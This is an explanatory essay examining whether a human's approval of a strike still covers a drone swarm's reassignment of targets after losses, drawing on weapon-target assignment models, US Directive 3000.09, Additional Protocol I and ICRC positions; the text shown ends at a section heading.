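# Does human approval of a strike carry over when a drone swarm reassigns the target after losses?

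## How a swarm reassigns a target after losing a drone

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that exchange data in flight and divide a job among themselves, without a person steering each one. Manufacturers are putting a similar ability into missiles and glide bombs, which are then called networked munitions. When either kind of group loses a member on the way to its targets, software can reassign that member's target to a survivor.

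The replacement drone may arrive later than the lost one would have, from another direction or with a different warhead, and it may put different people at risk. If someone with the authority to do so had already decided that the strike could go ahead, these changes raise the question of whether that approval still covers it. Few published documents address this directly. Most of the law and policy concerns approval in general, so an answer for reassignment has to come from applying those general rules.

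### Swarms and networked munitions

There is no agreed definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, uses a working definition of several robots that coordinate their actions in pursuit of a shared goal. The definition doesn't depend on size, and the experts cited in the report disagree about how many units are needed. Some would call two a swarm, while others would want at least forty. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) emphasizes communication within the group. In Verbruggen's account, an operator directs all or part of a swarm as a group, and the drones work out the rest among themselves. She calls many drones launched at once without such coordination only a "proto-swarm".

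Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* defines a swarm differently, as drones that fly without continuous human steering and identify targets on their own. It describes the Ukrainian attack on Russian bomber bases, in which people piloted the drones remotely and an autonomous system, trained on images of the bombers, took over if the signal failed. Verbruggen's test is more useful for reassignment, because a drone that can recognise a bomber unaided still cannot take over a neighbour's target if it neither receives data from its neighbours nor tracks them.

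Networked munitions also differ in how much they communicate. The defence publisher Janes quoted a project representative for Orchestrike, collaborative software from the European missile maker MBDA, as saying that today's networked weapons mostly allow retargeting and status reports. With Orchestrike, the weapons and their launch aircraft communicate in real time throughout the strike.

The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes routine combat use in which a person marks the area to attack and the drones set the timing and method among themselves. Verbruggen's estimate that operational military swarms were still a few decades off is therefore out of date, as is Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's description of them as not yet in service.

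### What a person approves before launch

With one remotely piloted aircraft, a person approves that aircraft's strike on a target. With a swarm, the operator may never approve a particular drone. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an arrangement in which an operator chooses the target and authorises the whole swarm to engage it, and the swarm then selects which drone to use by criteria such as distance and payload. Other operators review and approve a plan that pairs each drone with a target, so losing a drone changes the plan they approved.

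In the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme, small guided bombs shared data and coordinated in flight. *Golden Horde Colosseum*, a fact sheet from the Air Force Research Laboratory, calls the weapons semi-autonomous. Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, uses that term for weapons intended to engage only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Golden Horde's planners select the targets before launch. They also load rules of engagement that list the acceptable options and specify what a weapon does if it finds none of them.

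The bombs then coordinate by "plays", a term borrowed from American football. A play is a group behaviour that switches on or off when predefined conditions hold, and according to AFRL the weapons execute only plays from an approved list. So a person approves a set of possible behaviours in advance, and events in flight determine which of them occur. An official quoted in Military Times' *Air Force gearing up for first flight test of Golden Horde* (2020) stressed that operators still have to specify where the weapons can and cannot engage and what their priorities are, whether the instructions go in before take-off or arrive by radio during the flight.

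Limits on place and time can partly constrain a swarm without referring to individual drones. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny drones released from military aircraft, it asked for a flight plan for each one. No such plans existed because the drones work out their paths as they fly. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that the planners had to think instead about "a box" in which the swarm could operate.

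Planners may also give each target a numerical priority. *MBDA's advanced AI enabled missile simulator* (Oliver, 2024) describes a simulated Orchestrike raid on four targets, with priorities on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). After a loss, such priorities largely determine which drone goes to which target.

### From the loss to the new task

The software first has to detect the loss, and one sign is that a drone stops communicating. In July 2024, FlightGlobal reported on the same simulator, in which four missiles flew against an air-defence radar, two missile launchers and a hardened aircraft shelter. If one missile stopped communicating, the others treated it as lost and reallocated the targets so that a missile still went to the highest-priority target.

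A drone that goes silent may not be lost, though. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that radio links between units can be jammed, spoofed or hacked, and a drone with a jammed radio may still be flying towards its target. Reassigning the target would then send a second weapon to something the first is about to hit, although the person approved only one strike.

Next the software updates its lists of which drones remain, what they carry and which targets have not yet been hit. Where those lists are kept depends on the design. In a centralised swarm, one lead drone receives the operator's command and assigns tasks to the others. Destroying that leader could cripple the group, so designers can have another drone take over, for instance the survivor with the lowest tail number. In a decentralised swarm, each drone runs its own copy of the software and, Verbruggen notes, acts on local information without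 a picture of the whole. Two drones could presumably work for a while from lists that differ on which drones are still flying.

The swarm then recalculates which drone should go to which target. Operations researchers call this kind of problem weapon-target assignment and have studied it for decades. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, a 2007 article, defined the aim as minimising the total expected value of the surviving targets. It also reported that no exact method could yet solve even a case with 20 weapons and 20 targets. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, by Bertsimas and Paskov, suggests that this limit no longer holds. Basic models make the assignment once, while dynamic models repeat it in rounds, each starting from what the last one left, so reassignment after a loss is a new round.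 A decentralised swarm may replace the single central calculation with something like an auction, in which each drone transmits a numerical bid for how well placed it is and the best bidder gets the task.

The last step is to send out the new tasks, and designs differ on whether a person sees the change first. Lockheed Martin (2025) demonstrated a version in which an operator does, on a mission that involved no strike. Its software detected a simulated fuel problem on one drone, worked out several new plans within seconds and displayed them to the operator. After the operator picked one, the software moved the tasks to a second drone. In the Orchestrike scenario, the missiles reallocate the targets among themselves. MBDA nonetheless says that it keeps a human operator in the loop, and Oliver reports that the missiles act only within the boundaries of what the operator put in. Those two statements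 are compatible if the operator's role is to set the boundaries beforehand.

If a person approves the new pairing before the drone turns, that is a fresh approval, and the original one doesn't need to carry over. Whether it carries over matters when nobody approves the new pairing.

### A worked example

In this invented case, a person has approved strikes on a radar, a missile launcher and a truck after seeing a plan that pairs drones with targets. Planners have valued the radar at 10, the launcher at 6 and the truck at 2. Each of the four drones in the air has a 0.7 chance of destroying the target it goes to.

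Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the standard formula. The software looks for the assignment that makes this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{i} a_i\left(1-\prod_{j}(1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of target $i$, $p_{ij}$ is the chance that one weapon of type $j$ destroys it, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of type $j$ weapons sent to it. The product is the chance that every weapon sent to the target fails. One minus the product is the chance that at least one succeeds, and multiplying that by the target's value gives the target's contribution to the total.

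Two drones on the radar both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the radar contributes 10 × 0.91 = 9.1. One drone on the launcher contributes 6 × 0.7 = 4.2, and one on the truck contributes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The total is 14.7, the highest possible with four drones, because each drone goes where it adds the most. The first drone on the radar adds 7, the first on the launcher 4.2, the second on the radar 2.1 and the first on the truck 1.4. The next best use, a second drone on the launcher, would add 1.26.

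Now the defenders shoot down the launcher's drone.

| Drones on radar / launcher / truck | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 2 / 1 / 1 (before the loss) | 14.7 |
| 2 / 0 / 1 (after the loss, nothing moved) | 10.5 |
| 1 / 1 / 1 (one radar drone moves to the launcher) | 12.6 |
| 2 / 1 / 0 (the truck's drone moves to the launcher) | 13.3 |

The table leaves out some ways of assigning three identical drones to three targets, but none of them reaches 13.3. The software therefore moves the drone assigned to the truck to the launcher. No drone is now heading for the truck, which a person had also approved as a target. If the defenders had shot down the truck's drone instead, the software would not have reassigned any drones.

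The values planners assign to rank targets can also determine which drone replaces a lost one. If the radar were valued at 6 instead of 10, its second drone would add only 1.26, less than the 1.4 at the truck, so the software would send a drone from the radar to the launcher instead. That drone might take a different route.

The 0.7 is also questionable, because the formula treats each drone's chances as independent, and whatever shot down the first drone may still be there when the next one arrives. If the replacement's chance is really 0.3, sending it to the launcher has an expected value of 1.8, against 1.4 for leaving it on the truck, so the software still sends it. It would leave the drone on the truck only if the chance were below about 0.23.

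The surviving drone reaches the launcher seven minutes later than the lost one would have, from the east instead of the north, and with a heavier warhead. The total of 13.3 reflects none of these changes. The formula has no term for civilians, so the total would be the same whether the launcher stood in an empty field or beside a school, even though a new route and a bigger blast can change who gets hurt. It also has no term for the operator's reason for approving the strike. Perhaps the operator wanted the launcher destroyed before a helicopter flight came within its range. Seven minutes later the flight may be over, but the formula would still give the launcher a value of 6.

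The formula could account for expected harm to civilians, either as a penalty or as a ban on certain pairings of drone and target. Norkin sets out similar variants that subtract the cost of the weapons used or require a minimum probability of destroying a given target. None of these standard variants includes civilian harm, though, and someone would have to estimate it for each drone, route and time. A real system may also apply its limits outside the formula, as Golden Horde does with its rules of engagement, so the formula alone is weak evidence of how any fielded weapon behaves. It does show that a reassignment can be the best available by the software's own measure even when the facts that a person weighed have changed completely.

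### Approved targets and new ones

The launcher in the example was on the approved list from the start. Suppose instead that the truck's drone detects a second, unlisted launcher on its way. Software could add it as a fourth target with a value of 6 and run the same sum, and the drone would turn towards it, again because 4.2 is more than 1.4. But no person has approved a strike on the second launcher.

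There is no approval to carry over for the unlisted launcher. Whether a weapon may engage it at all is part of the wider debate about autonomous weapons, which UN talks have covered since 2014. From here on, "reassignment" means only switching from one approved target to another.

The boundary is not always this clear. Under Directive 3000.09, an operator may select a specific target group, such as a tank formation, and a drone that switches from one tank in that formation to another stays within that selection. Approval is harder to classify when the operator marks an area, as in the Ukrainian missions, because a vehicle that nobody had considered may drive into the area after it is marked.

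There are three possible views on whether approval carries over for the launcher that was on the list. The first is that approval covers the target, so any drone in the group may destroy the launcher. The second is that approval covers only the particular attack, since the law of war attaches its duties of care towards civilians to each attack. A later strike from the east with a heavier warhead would then need its own decision. The third is that the replacement drone may strike only if it stays within the limits of time, place, weapon and expected harm that the operator set beforehand.

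## The view that approval belongs to the target

On the first view, the operator in the worked example decided that the swarm could destroy the launcher. The drone first assigned to the strike was only the means, so replacing it doesn't change that decision. The view is plausible only if the replacement comes from the force that the approval covered, which here means the four drones in the air and not a nearby aircraft from another unit.

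Much of the written support for this view is American. Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects their targets. It has no provision on one weapon taking over a target from another, so any conclusion drawn from it about reassignment is an inference from general rules.

### Choices that Directive 3000.09 leaves to software

The latest published version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

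A weapon can still count as semi-autonomous when its software finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, ranks the ones an operator has selected, decides when to fire, guides the weapon in its final approach to the target, and performs other functions. The only condition is that the operator keeps control over the decision about which targets or groups of targets to engage.

When the software in the worked example sends the truck's drone to the launcher, it ranks the launcher above the truck and sets a new time for the strike. Both tasks are on the list. The list doesn't include assigning a particular drone to a particular target, but doing so doesn't reduce the operator's control over which targets the swarm engages. The operator had selected the launcher, and the swarm attacks only targets the operator selected.

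This reading treats the swarm as one weapon. If each drone were a separate weapon system, an operator-selected target might mean one selected for that particular drone, and nobody selected the launcher for the drone originally assigned to the truck. The Directive takes its definition of a weapon system from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, quotes it in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). It covers a combination of one or more weapons with the equipment, people and means of delivery needed for self-sufficiency. Four drones that share software and an operator fit this definition. Drones that two units launched separately, each with its own operator, fit it less well, so the argument is weaker for a survivor from a neighbouring swarm.

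An operator can also select a specific target group, such as a tank formation. The Department of Defense requires the group to be discrete, so a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank, doesn't qualify. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, an annotated copy of the new text, Paul Scharre (2023) calls this definition the text's most significant clarification. He led the working group that drafted the original Directive in 2012, and he writes that the term had caused considerable confusion because it was undefined.

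Under the definition, an operator can select a tank formation without deciding which tank each weapon will hit, and the weapons still count as semi-autonomous. This supports the target view, because an operator who selects an individual launcher has decided more than that, and it would be odd to let software choose the tank but require a fresh human decision before it chooses the drone. But the comparison supports only letting software choose the drone. An operator who selects a formation can consider who is near it at the time, while a later strike on the launcher may endanger people who weren't there before. A formation may also disperse, which raises the separate problem of whether it is still the same group.

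A weapon's class also determines how much scrutiny it gets. Most autonomous weapons need a senior review, in which three senior officials must approve them before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. A swarm that switches only among selected targets could therefore enter service without the review, while one that can also add the unlisted launcher from the worked example would normally need it.

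But that is approval of a type of weapon, which is what "approval" means almost everywhere in the Directive. A particular use of a semi-autonomous weapon can still go beyond what its operator approved. Whatever the weapon's class, the people who authorise, direct or operate it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The definition of an unintended engagement comes closer to addressing individual strikes. It covers the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. A replacement drone that hits the launcher has hit an intended target, so the strike does not meet this part of the definition. But the definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. If the launcher stands beside a school and the replacement's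 heavier warhead kills people inside, the strike could be an unintended engagement even though the launcher was the right target.

### The 2012 clause on lost communications

The sentence that most favours the target view was in the first version of the Directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), but has since been removed. It said that if communications were degraded or lost, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms were not to select and engage, on their own, any target or group that an authorised human operator had not "previously selected".

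The rule fits reassignment well, because a swarm under attack may lose drones and its link to the operator at about the same time. The rule required an operator to have already selected the target, but not to have selected it for the weapon now attacking.

Still, the rule barred attacks on new targets without giving permission to strike old ones at any time and in any way. Work leaves out the words on lost communications and quotes the rule as a general statement about semi-autonomous weapons, which makes it look broader than it was.

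The 2023 version has no such rule. Scharre, who comments only on the changes he considers most significant, doesn't mention the omission. The department may have thought the rule redundant, since the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon already limits it to targets that an operator has selected. Under both versions, a swarm designed to pick new targets when its link failed would normally have needed senior review, so the omission probably changed little. The rule was the most explicit support for the target view, but the definition still supports it.

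The two versions differ on four points that matter for reassignment:

| Point | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "target selection" | Determining that a target is to be engaged | Identifying a target for engagement |
| Specific target group | Term used without a definition | A discrete group, such as one tank formation |
| Lost communications | No engaging of targets that an operator had not already selected | No equivalent rule |
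| Limits on completing an engagement | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints |

The target view relies on inferring approval from selection, and the new wording on target selection weakens that inference. In 2012, selecting a target meant determining that forces were to engage it, which is close to approving a strike. In 2023 it means identifying a target for engagement, which someone can do before anyone has decided to strike. An operator who has selected the launcher in the newer sense has not necessarily approved a strike on it.

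### Salvos, submunitions and follow-up strikes

A second argument comes from military practice. When planners send several missiles at one target, they expect defenders to stop some. Under the 2018 edition of *Joint Publication 3-60*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, planners can run attrition models to estimate the probability that a weapon will reach its target. A commander who approves a salvo of four missiles may expect two to arrive without knowing which two, so the approval has to cover whichever ones get through.

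In an ordinary salvo, though, each missile flies to its planned target even if others are lost, whereas a reassigned drone flies to a target that the plan did not assign to it. Work expects weapons that coordinate after launch to make such substitutions. He writes that collaborative salvos will compensate for weapons lost to enemy defences, so planners can send fewer weapons for the same effect. He presents this as a military benefit and doesn't discuss whether a person must approve each substitution. The saving would presumably shrink if a surviving weapon had to wait for approval every time.

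Munitions that release smaller munitions are a closer precedent. The CBU-105, which US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, steers itself to a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small weapons called skeets over an area of up to about 1,500 by 500 feet. Each skeet picks a vehicle using its own laser and infrared sensors. According to Work, the Pentagon considers such weapons semi-autonomous because a person selects the group.

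Work acknowledges that some people read the Directive differently, because no operator selects the individual vehicles. He replies that the definition expressly allows an operator to select a group, and that once a human approves an attack on a specific group, weapons may autonomously destroy any target within it. He adds that human control of each skeet would be impractical, because skeets strike within seconds of release, so a single bomb would need 40 operators.

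Work also proposes principles for US forces. Under them, once a person starts a sequence of actions intended to end in lethal force, weapons may complete it without further human oversight. The sequence meets the standard of human judgement as long as the weapon's choice of target is tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. In the worked example, the replacement drone therefore needs no new approval, because its strike belongs to a sequence that the operator began.

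These principles are a former official's proposal. They require the weapon to stay within authorised bounds, including bounds of space and time. They also require anyone who authorises an attack to have enough information about its context, such as whether civilians are in the area.

The CBU-105 is good evidence that US forces let a person approve a set of targets and let machines match the weapons to them, but it is weaker evidence about replacement after a loss. Its 40 skeets are alike and strike the same area at nearly the same moment, so whoever approves the release can judge the danger to civilians once, no matter which skeet hits which vehicle. In the worked example, that danger depends on which drone goes where. The comparison would be much closer if the four drones were identical and all due at the launcher within seconds of each other.

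Follow-up strikes may be another precedent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that after a confirmed miss a reattack "may be authorized" based on the target's priority and the weapons available. Neither criterion concerns the first weapon or how it attacked, which fits the view that approval belongs to the target. But the wording implies that someone authorises the second strike, so the first approval did not cover it automatically.

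The requirement of a confirmed miss matters too, since a drone that has only gone silent may still reach its target.

### What US doctrine validates

Joint Publication 3-60 describes targeting as a cycle of six phases. In the second phase, staff check whether each candidate target fits the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Targets that pass this check, called validation, go on a joint target list. Staff match weapons to targets in the third phase, so validation doesn't depend on a particular weapon, and losing a drone doesn't undo it. In the worked example, the launcher would remain a validated target whichever drone was left to strike it.

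Planners give a scheduled target a specific time, but they prepare the attack on an on-call target without one because the commander expects to locate the target later. A replacement that reaches an on-call target seven minutes later than the first weapon would have might still follow the plan.

However, validation is separate from approval. For strikes that staff arrange during current operations, the Joint Chiefs of Staff list a validated target and an approved engagement as two results of the same step. The order to engage then goes to the unit or weapon system that staff have selected. Validating the launcher means confirming that it is a lawful target and that striking it would serve the commander's objectives, while approving the engagement means allowing a chosen option for striking it to go ahead. In doctrine, validation applies to the target, while approval looks much more like a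 decision about one strike.

The estimates behind the second decision also depend on the pairing of weapon and target. The Joint Chiefs call them "situation-specific" and warn that relatively minor variations can change them. If one of these estimates, the expected harm to civilians, exceeds criteria set for the theatre, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. A replacement drone with a heavier warhead could exceed those criteria, and the officer who approved the first drone would then have no authority to approve the replacement.

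A defender of the target view can answer that planners may consider more than one pairing of weapon and target. Doctrine calls for several options for each target or aimpoint, and for an estimate of the collateral damage from each type of weapon planners anticipate using. A commander who has seen the estimates for both warheads can approve the use of either, so the replacement is already approved when it takes over the target. Doctrine can also attach limits to the target itself. A restricted target is valid but has specific restrictions on how forces may attack it, such as a ban on cluster munitions, and these would apply to any weapon that takes over the target.

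### The duty to stop or ask

The Directive also contains a rule that limits the target view. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

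The 2012 rule set only a time limit. Scharre points out that the area limit is new and concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the department softened the standard from measures that "ensure" the result to measures that provide "sufficient confidence" in it.

Suppose the operator wanted the launcher destroyed before the helicopters came within its range, and the replacement drone would arrive after that. The strike would fall outside the intended timeframe, so the drone would have to turn away or ask the operator. The operator's selection of the launcher isn't enough to satisfy the rule, because the rule applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which by definition are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

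Seven minutes might not matter without the helicopters or some other reason for urgency. The approach from the east would break the rule only if it took the drone outside the intended area, or if the commander had ruled it out as an operational constraint. Whether the heavier warhead breaks the rule also depends on whether the commander's constraints excluded it. So a change of time, direction or weapon doesn't automatically trigger the duty to stop or ask.

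If the original approval authorizes the replacement's strike, its limits apply to that strike too. If the replacement is continuing the first engagement, the first time limit still applies. The Directive doesn't define "engagement", so someone could call the strike a new engagement with a new timeframe. But a new engagement would also need a human decision, and the only one available is the decision that began the first, which came with the original time limit.

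Work describes a case in which the Pentagon took such limits seriously. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers, could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack whatever matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders worried about unintended engagements, especially as the search area or mission length grew. Work connects the decision to the Directive's rule on time, and adds that a data link could have solved the problem at extra cost and with new vulnerabilities. This weapon searched for its own targets, so the case is only indirect evidence about a drone that takes over a target a person selected.

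Supporters of the target view have a good reply to the objection. The rule depends on what commanders and operators intend, and they can intend for one drone to replace another. If an operator authorises a whole swarm to engage a target, as in the arrangement Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, and expects that some drones will not arrive, a surviving drone that takes over is doing what the operator intended.

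This depends on what the operator knew. The Directive requires displays and controls that make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. Operators can intend for the swarm to reassign targets if they know that it does so, but not if they believe that each drone is tied to a single target.

The reply also covers only part of the objection. A commander can intend that another drone may take over without intending that it may do so at any time, along any route and with any warhead. A commander worried about the helicopters might accept a replacement that arrived late but ahead of them, but not one that arrived after they had passed. Defenders of the target view can justify the first strike by appealing to intent, but not the second. If they accept this, they are close to conditional approval, in which the approval itself includes such limits.

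A drone can follow only the limits that someone has given it. Golden Horde's planners, for example, load rules of engagement before launch. If the operator never entered the deadline, the replacement drone would carry out the strike after the deadline had passed, contrary to the operator's intentions. The drone would be working as designed, and nothing on board would detect the problem.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the Directive

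The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, has since ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) to update the Directive within 90 days, with annual reviews to follow. The White House wants the update to keep pace with AI and to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The order to update the Directive doesn't mention reassignment or the duty to stop or ask.

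Some members of Congress worried that a fast rewrite would remove safeguards. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June that the 2023 Directive kept weapons within geographic limits and allowed people to terminate their use. The duty to stop or ask depends on both the limits and the ability to terminate. Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host US forces, and requested answers by 26 June.

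DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, which reported the letter, also noted that the department had said little about how it applies the Directive to specific weapons. That makes it hard for outsiders to learn whether officials have ever ruled on a swarm that reassigns targets.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would write the Directive's review process into law. It would also require that human operators can supervise these systems and intervene or terminate their use, and that the systems record their target selection data and logic. After a reassignment, investigators could use those records to see why a drone had turned towards the launcher. But none of the provisions Liang describes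 settles whether approval of a target covers a replacement weapon.

The House committee's version instructs the Pentagon to update the Directive and gives it more discretion. Liang called the Senate rules' passage through Congress uncertain. In October, the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still treated the final bill's contents as undecided.

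The effect of a rewrite of the Directive on the target view would depend on which provisions it kept. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. If the new version kept the definitions of a semi-autonomous weapon and a specific target group, the main textual argument for the view would remain. Dropping the duty to stop or ask would remove the main objection within the Directive, but the duties imposed by the law of war would still apply.

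The 90 days ended on 3 September, and by early December 2026 there was no public confirmation of a new text. On 2 December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the Pentagon's timetable for a planned command that would unite its scattered drone efforts. The milestones she lists include guidance to the armed forces, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander, but not a revised Directive. The department may have missed its deadline or issued an update without publishing it.

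## The view that approval belongs to the particular attack

In the worked example, the operator approved a strike by one drone that was due to reach the launcher from the north at a particular minute. The replacement drone arrives seven minutes later, from the east, with a heavier warhead. On the second view, this is a different strike, and a person has to decide on it.

The main support for this view is the law of war, which regulates attacks as well as targets. A launcher may be a lawful target all day, but a strike on it can be lawful at noon and unlawful ten minutes later if children have come out of the school next to it.

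The central text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds more than 170 states, including Russia and Ukraine. It imposes duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, but it doesn't require a formal approval for each weapon, and its drafters did not have reassignment in mind. The case for a new decision when a target is reassigned is therefore an inference from those duties.

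### What the Protocol requires for each attack

Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. It sets no minimum or maximum size, so a single shot and a raid by a hundred aircraft could each be one attack. Whether a replacement drone's strike is a separate attack is therefore open to dispute, but this section treats it as one for now.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military. Article 52 defines a military objective partly by the advantage that destroying it offers "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a check made for the first strike can go out of date. Seven minutes is unlikely to matter for a missile launcher, which is military whatever it is doing. But if the truck was a lawful target only because it was carrying ammunition, its crew may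 have unloaded it before the replacement drone arrives.

They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. The means are the weapons, and the methods are the ways of using them, including the time and direction of approach. This duty applies even when the expected harm is far from excessive. Reassigning a target is directly relevant to this duty because it involves choosing a new weapon, and usually a new time and direction too.

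Suppose the two drones heading for the radar carry the same light warhead as the one that was lost. The software sent the truck's drone, which has a heavier warhead, to the launcher because that gave an expected value of 13.3, compared with 12.6 for moving one of the radar's drones. A person who knew about the school might well have accepted the lower value. The law would not always require that choice, since states generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. A commander who badly needed the radar destroyed could defend sending the truck's drone. But neither the software nor any person weighed the military advantage of doing so against the risk to the school.

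Reassignment can also affect proportionality. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The heavier warhead raises the expected harm, and if the helicopters that the launcher threatened have already flown past, the advantage is smaller. The officer judged the first strike proportionate on the basis of a different expected harm and advantage.

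The last duty applies after the decision. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. This duty isn't limited to those who plan or decide on an attack, so it also covers those who carry it out. For this purpose, parts of a strike already under way can be assessed separately. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of the Grdelica railway bridge in Serbia, for instance, considered the second bomb separately from the first.

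These duties are the best argument for tying approval to the particular attack. The law requires people to choose the weapon and weigh the harm. If software changes the weapon, time and direction of a strike, and no person has considered the new combination, nobody has done what Article 57 requires for the strike that actually happens.

Supporters of this view should accept that the law requires an assessment by a person but allows that person to make it early. If the staff had compared both warheads and both routes before launch and found both options acceptable, someone would already have decided on the replacement's strike. A change is material only if it could alter the answer to one of the questions in Article 57: whether the objective is military, whether a less harmful weapon or method is available, and whether the harm is excessive. Swapping one drone for an identical one that arrives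 ten seconds later over the same empty field could not alter any of those answers.

### States outside the Protocol

The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey are not parties to it either. These states are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as legally binding.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which the Geneva Conventions entrust with humanitarian tasks in war, published a large study of customary law in 2005. The study concluded that all four duties are customary. The Yugoslav war-crimes tribunal had taken a similar view of Article 57 in its 2000 Kupreškić judgment, noting that no state seemed to contest it.

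| Duty | Protocol I | Rule in the ICRC's 2005 study | What a reassignment can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify that the objective is military | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 | How recent the check is |
| Choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 | Warhead, route and time |
| Refrain from attacks whose expected harm is excessive | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 and 18 | Both the harm and the advantage |
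| Cancel or suspend when the facts change | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 | Whether anyone is placed to notice |

The US government criticised the study's methods, so the study's rules are not an agreed statement of what binds American forces. The US position differs little on the main points, though, as the Pentagon's Law of War Manual includes both the ban on excessive harm and a duty to take feasible precautions when planning and conducting attacks.

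The treaty says that the attack "shall be" cancelled or suspended, while the customary rule, as the ICRC's study formulates it, requires each party to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it. If a swarm has lost its radio link, an American officer could argue that nothing was feasible. That argument would be harder for an officer from a state that is party to the Protocol, though perhaps not by much. Britain, for example, declared when it ratified the Protocol in 1998 that the duty extends only to those with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack.

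### Limits of time, place and situation

Since 2021 the ICRC has said that states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, ban those aimed at people, and restrict the rest. The restrictions would limit the types of target, the situations of use, and the duration, area and scale of use. The ICRC ties them to human judgement and control over a specific attack, but doesn't argue that a person must approve every drone. Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reports that in 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly called for limits on where, when and for how long such weapons operate.

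These limits matter because a commander decides on the basis of facts about one place at one time. The longer a weapon stays in the air and the further it can roam, the less those facts describe the place where it strikes. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what is struck, or when and where. Part of this objection doesn't apply to a swarm that reassigns only listed targets, because the operator knows what the drones may hit, though not when or from which side.

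The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of military objective. Missiles, tanks, radars and warships are military objectives by nature. Other objects become military objectives through their use, purpose or location, such as a civilian bus while it carries soldiers. The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to the first kind, because an object of the second kind may have regained its protection by the time of the strike. On this reasoning, a late replacement is much less worrying when it heads for the launcher than when it heads for the truck.

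According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against military objectives by nature, in places without civilians and often under human supervision. The paper lists swarm development and looser constraints on where and against what these weapons operate among the trends that could erode existing legal limits.

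All this concerns weapons that select their own targets, so applying it to a launcher that a person selected as a target is an extension. The ICRC's limits on target type would add little in that case. Its limits on time, area and situation carry over more easily, because a changed arrival time makes a commander's information out of date regardless of who picked the target.

### Article 36 and the attack as the unit of control

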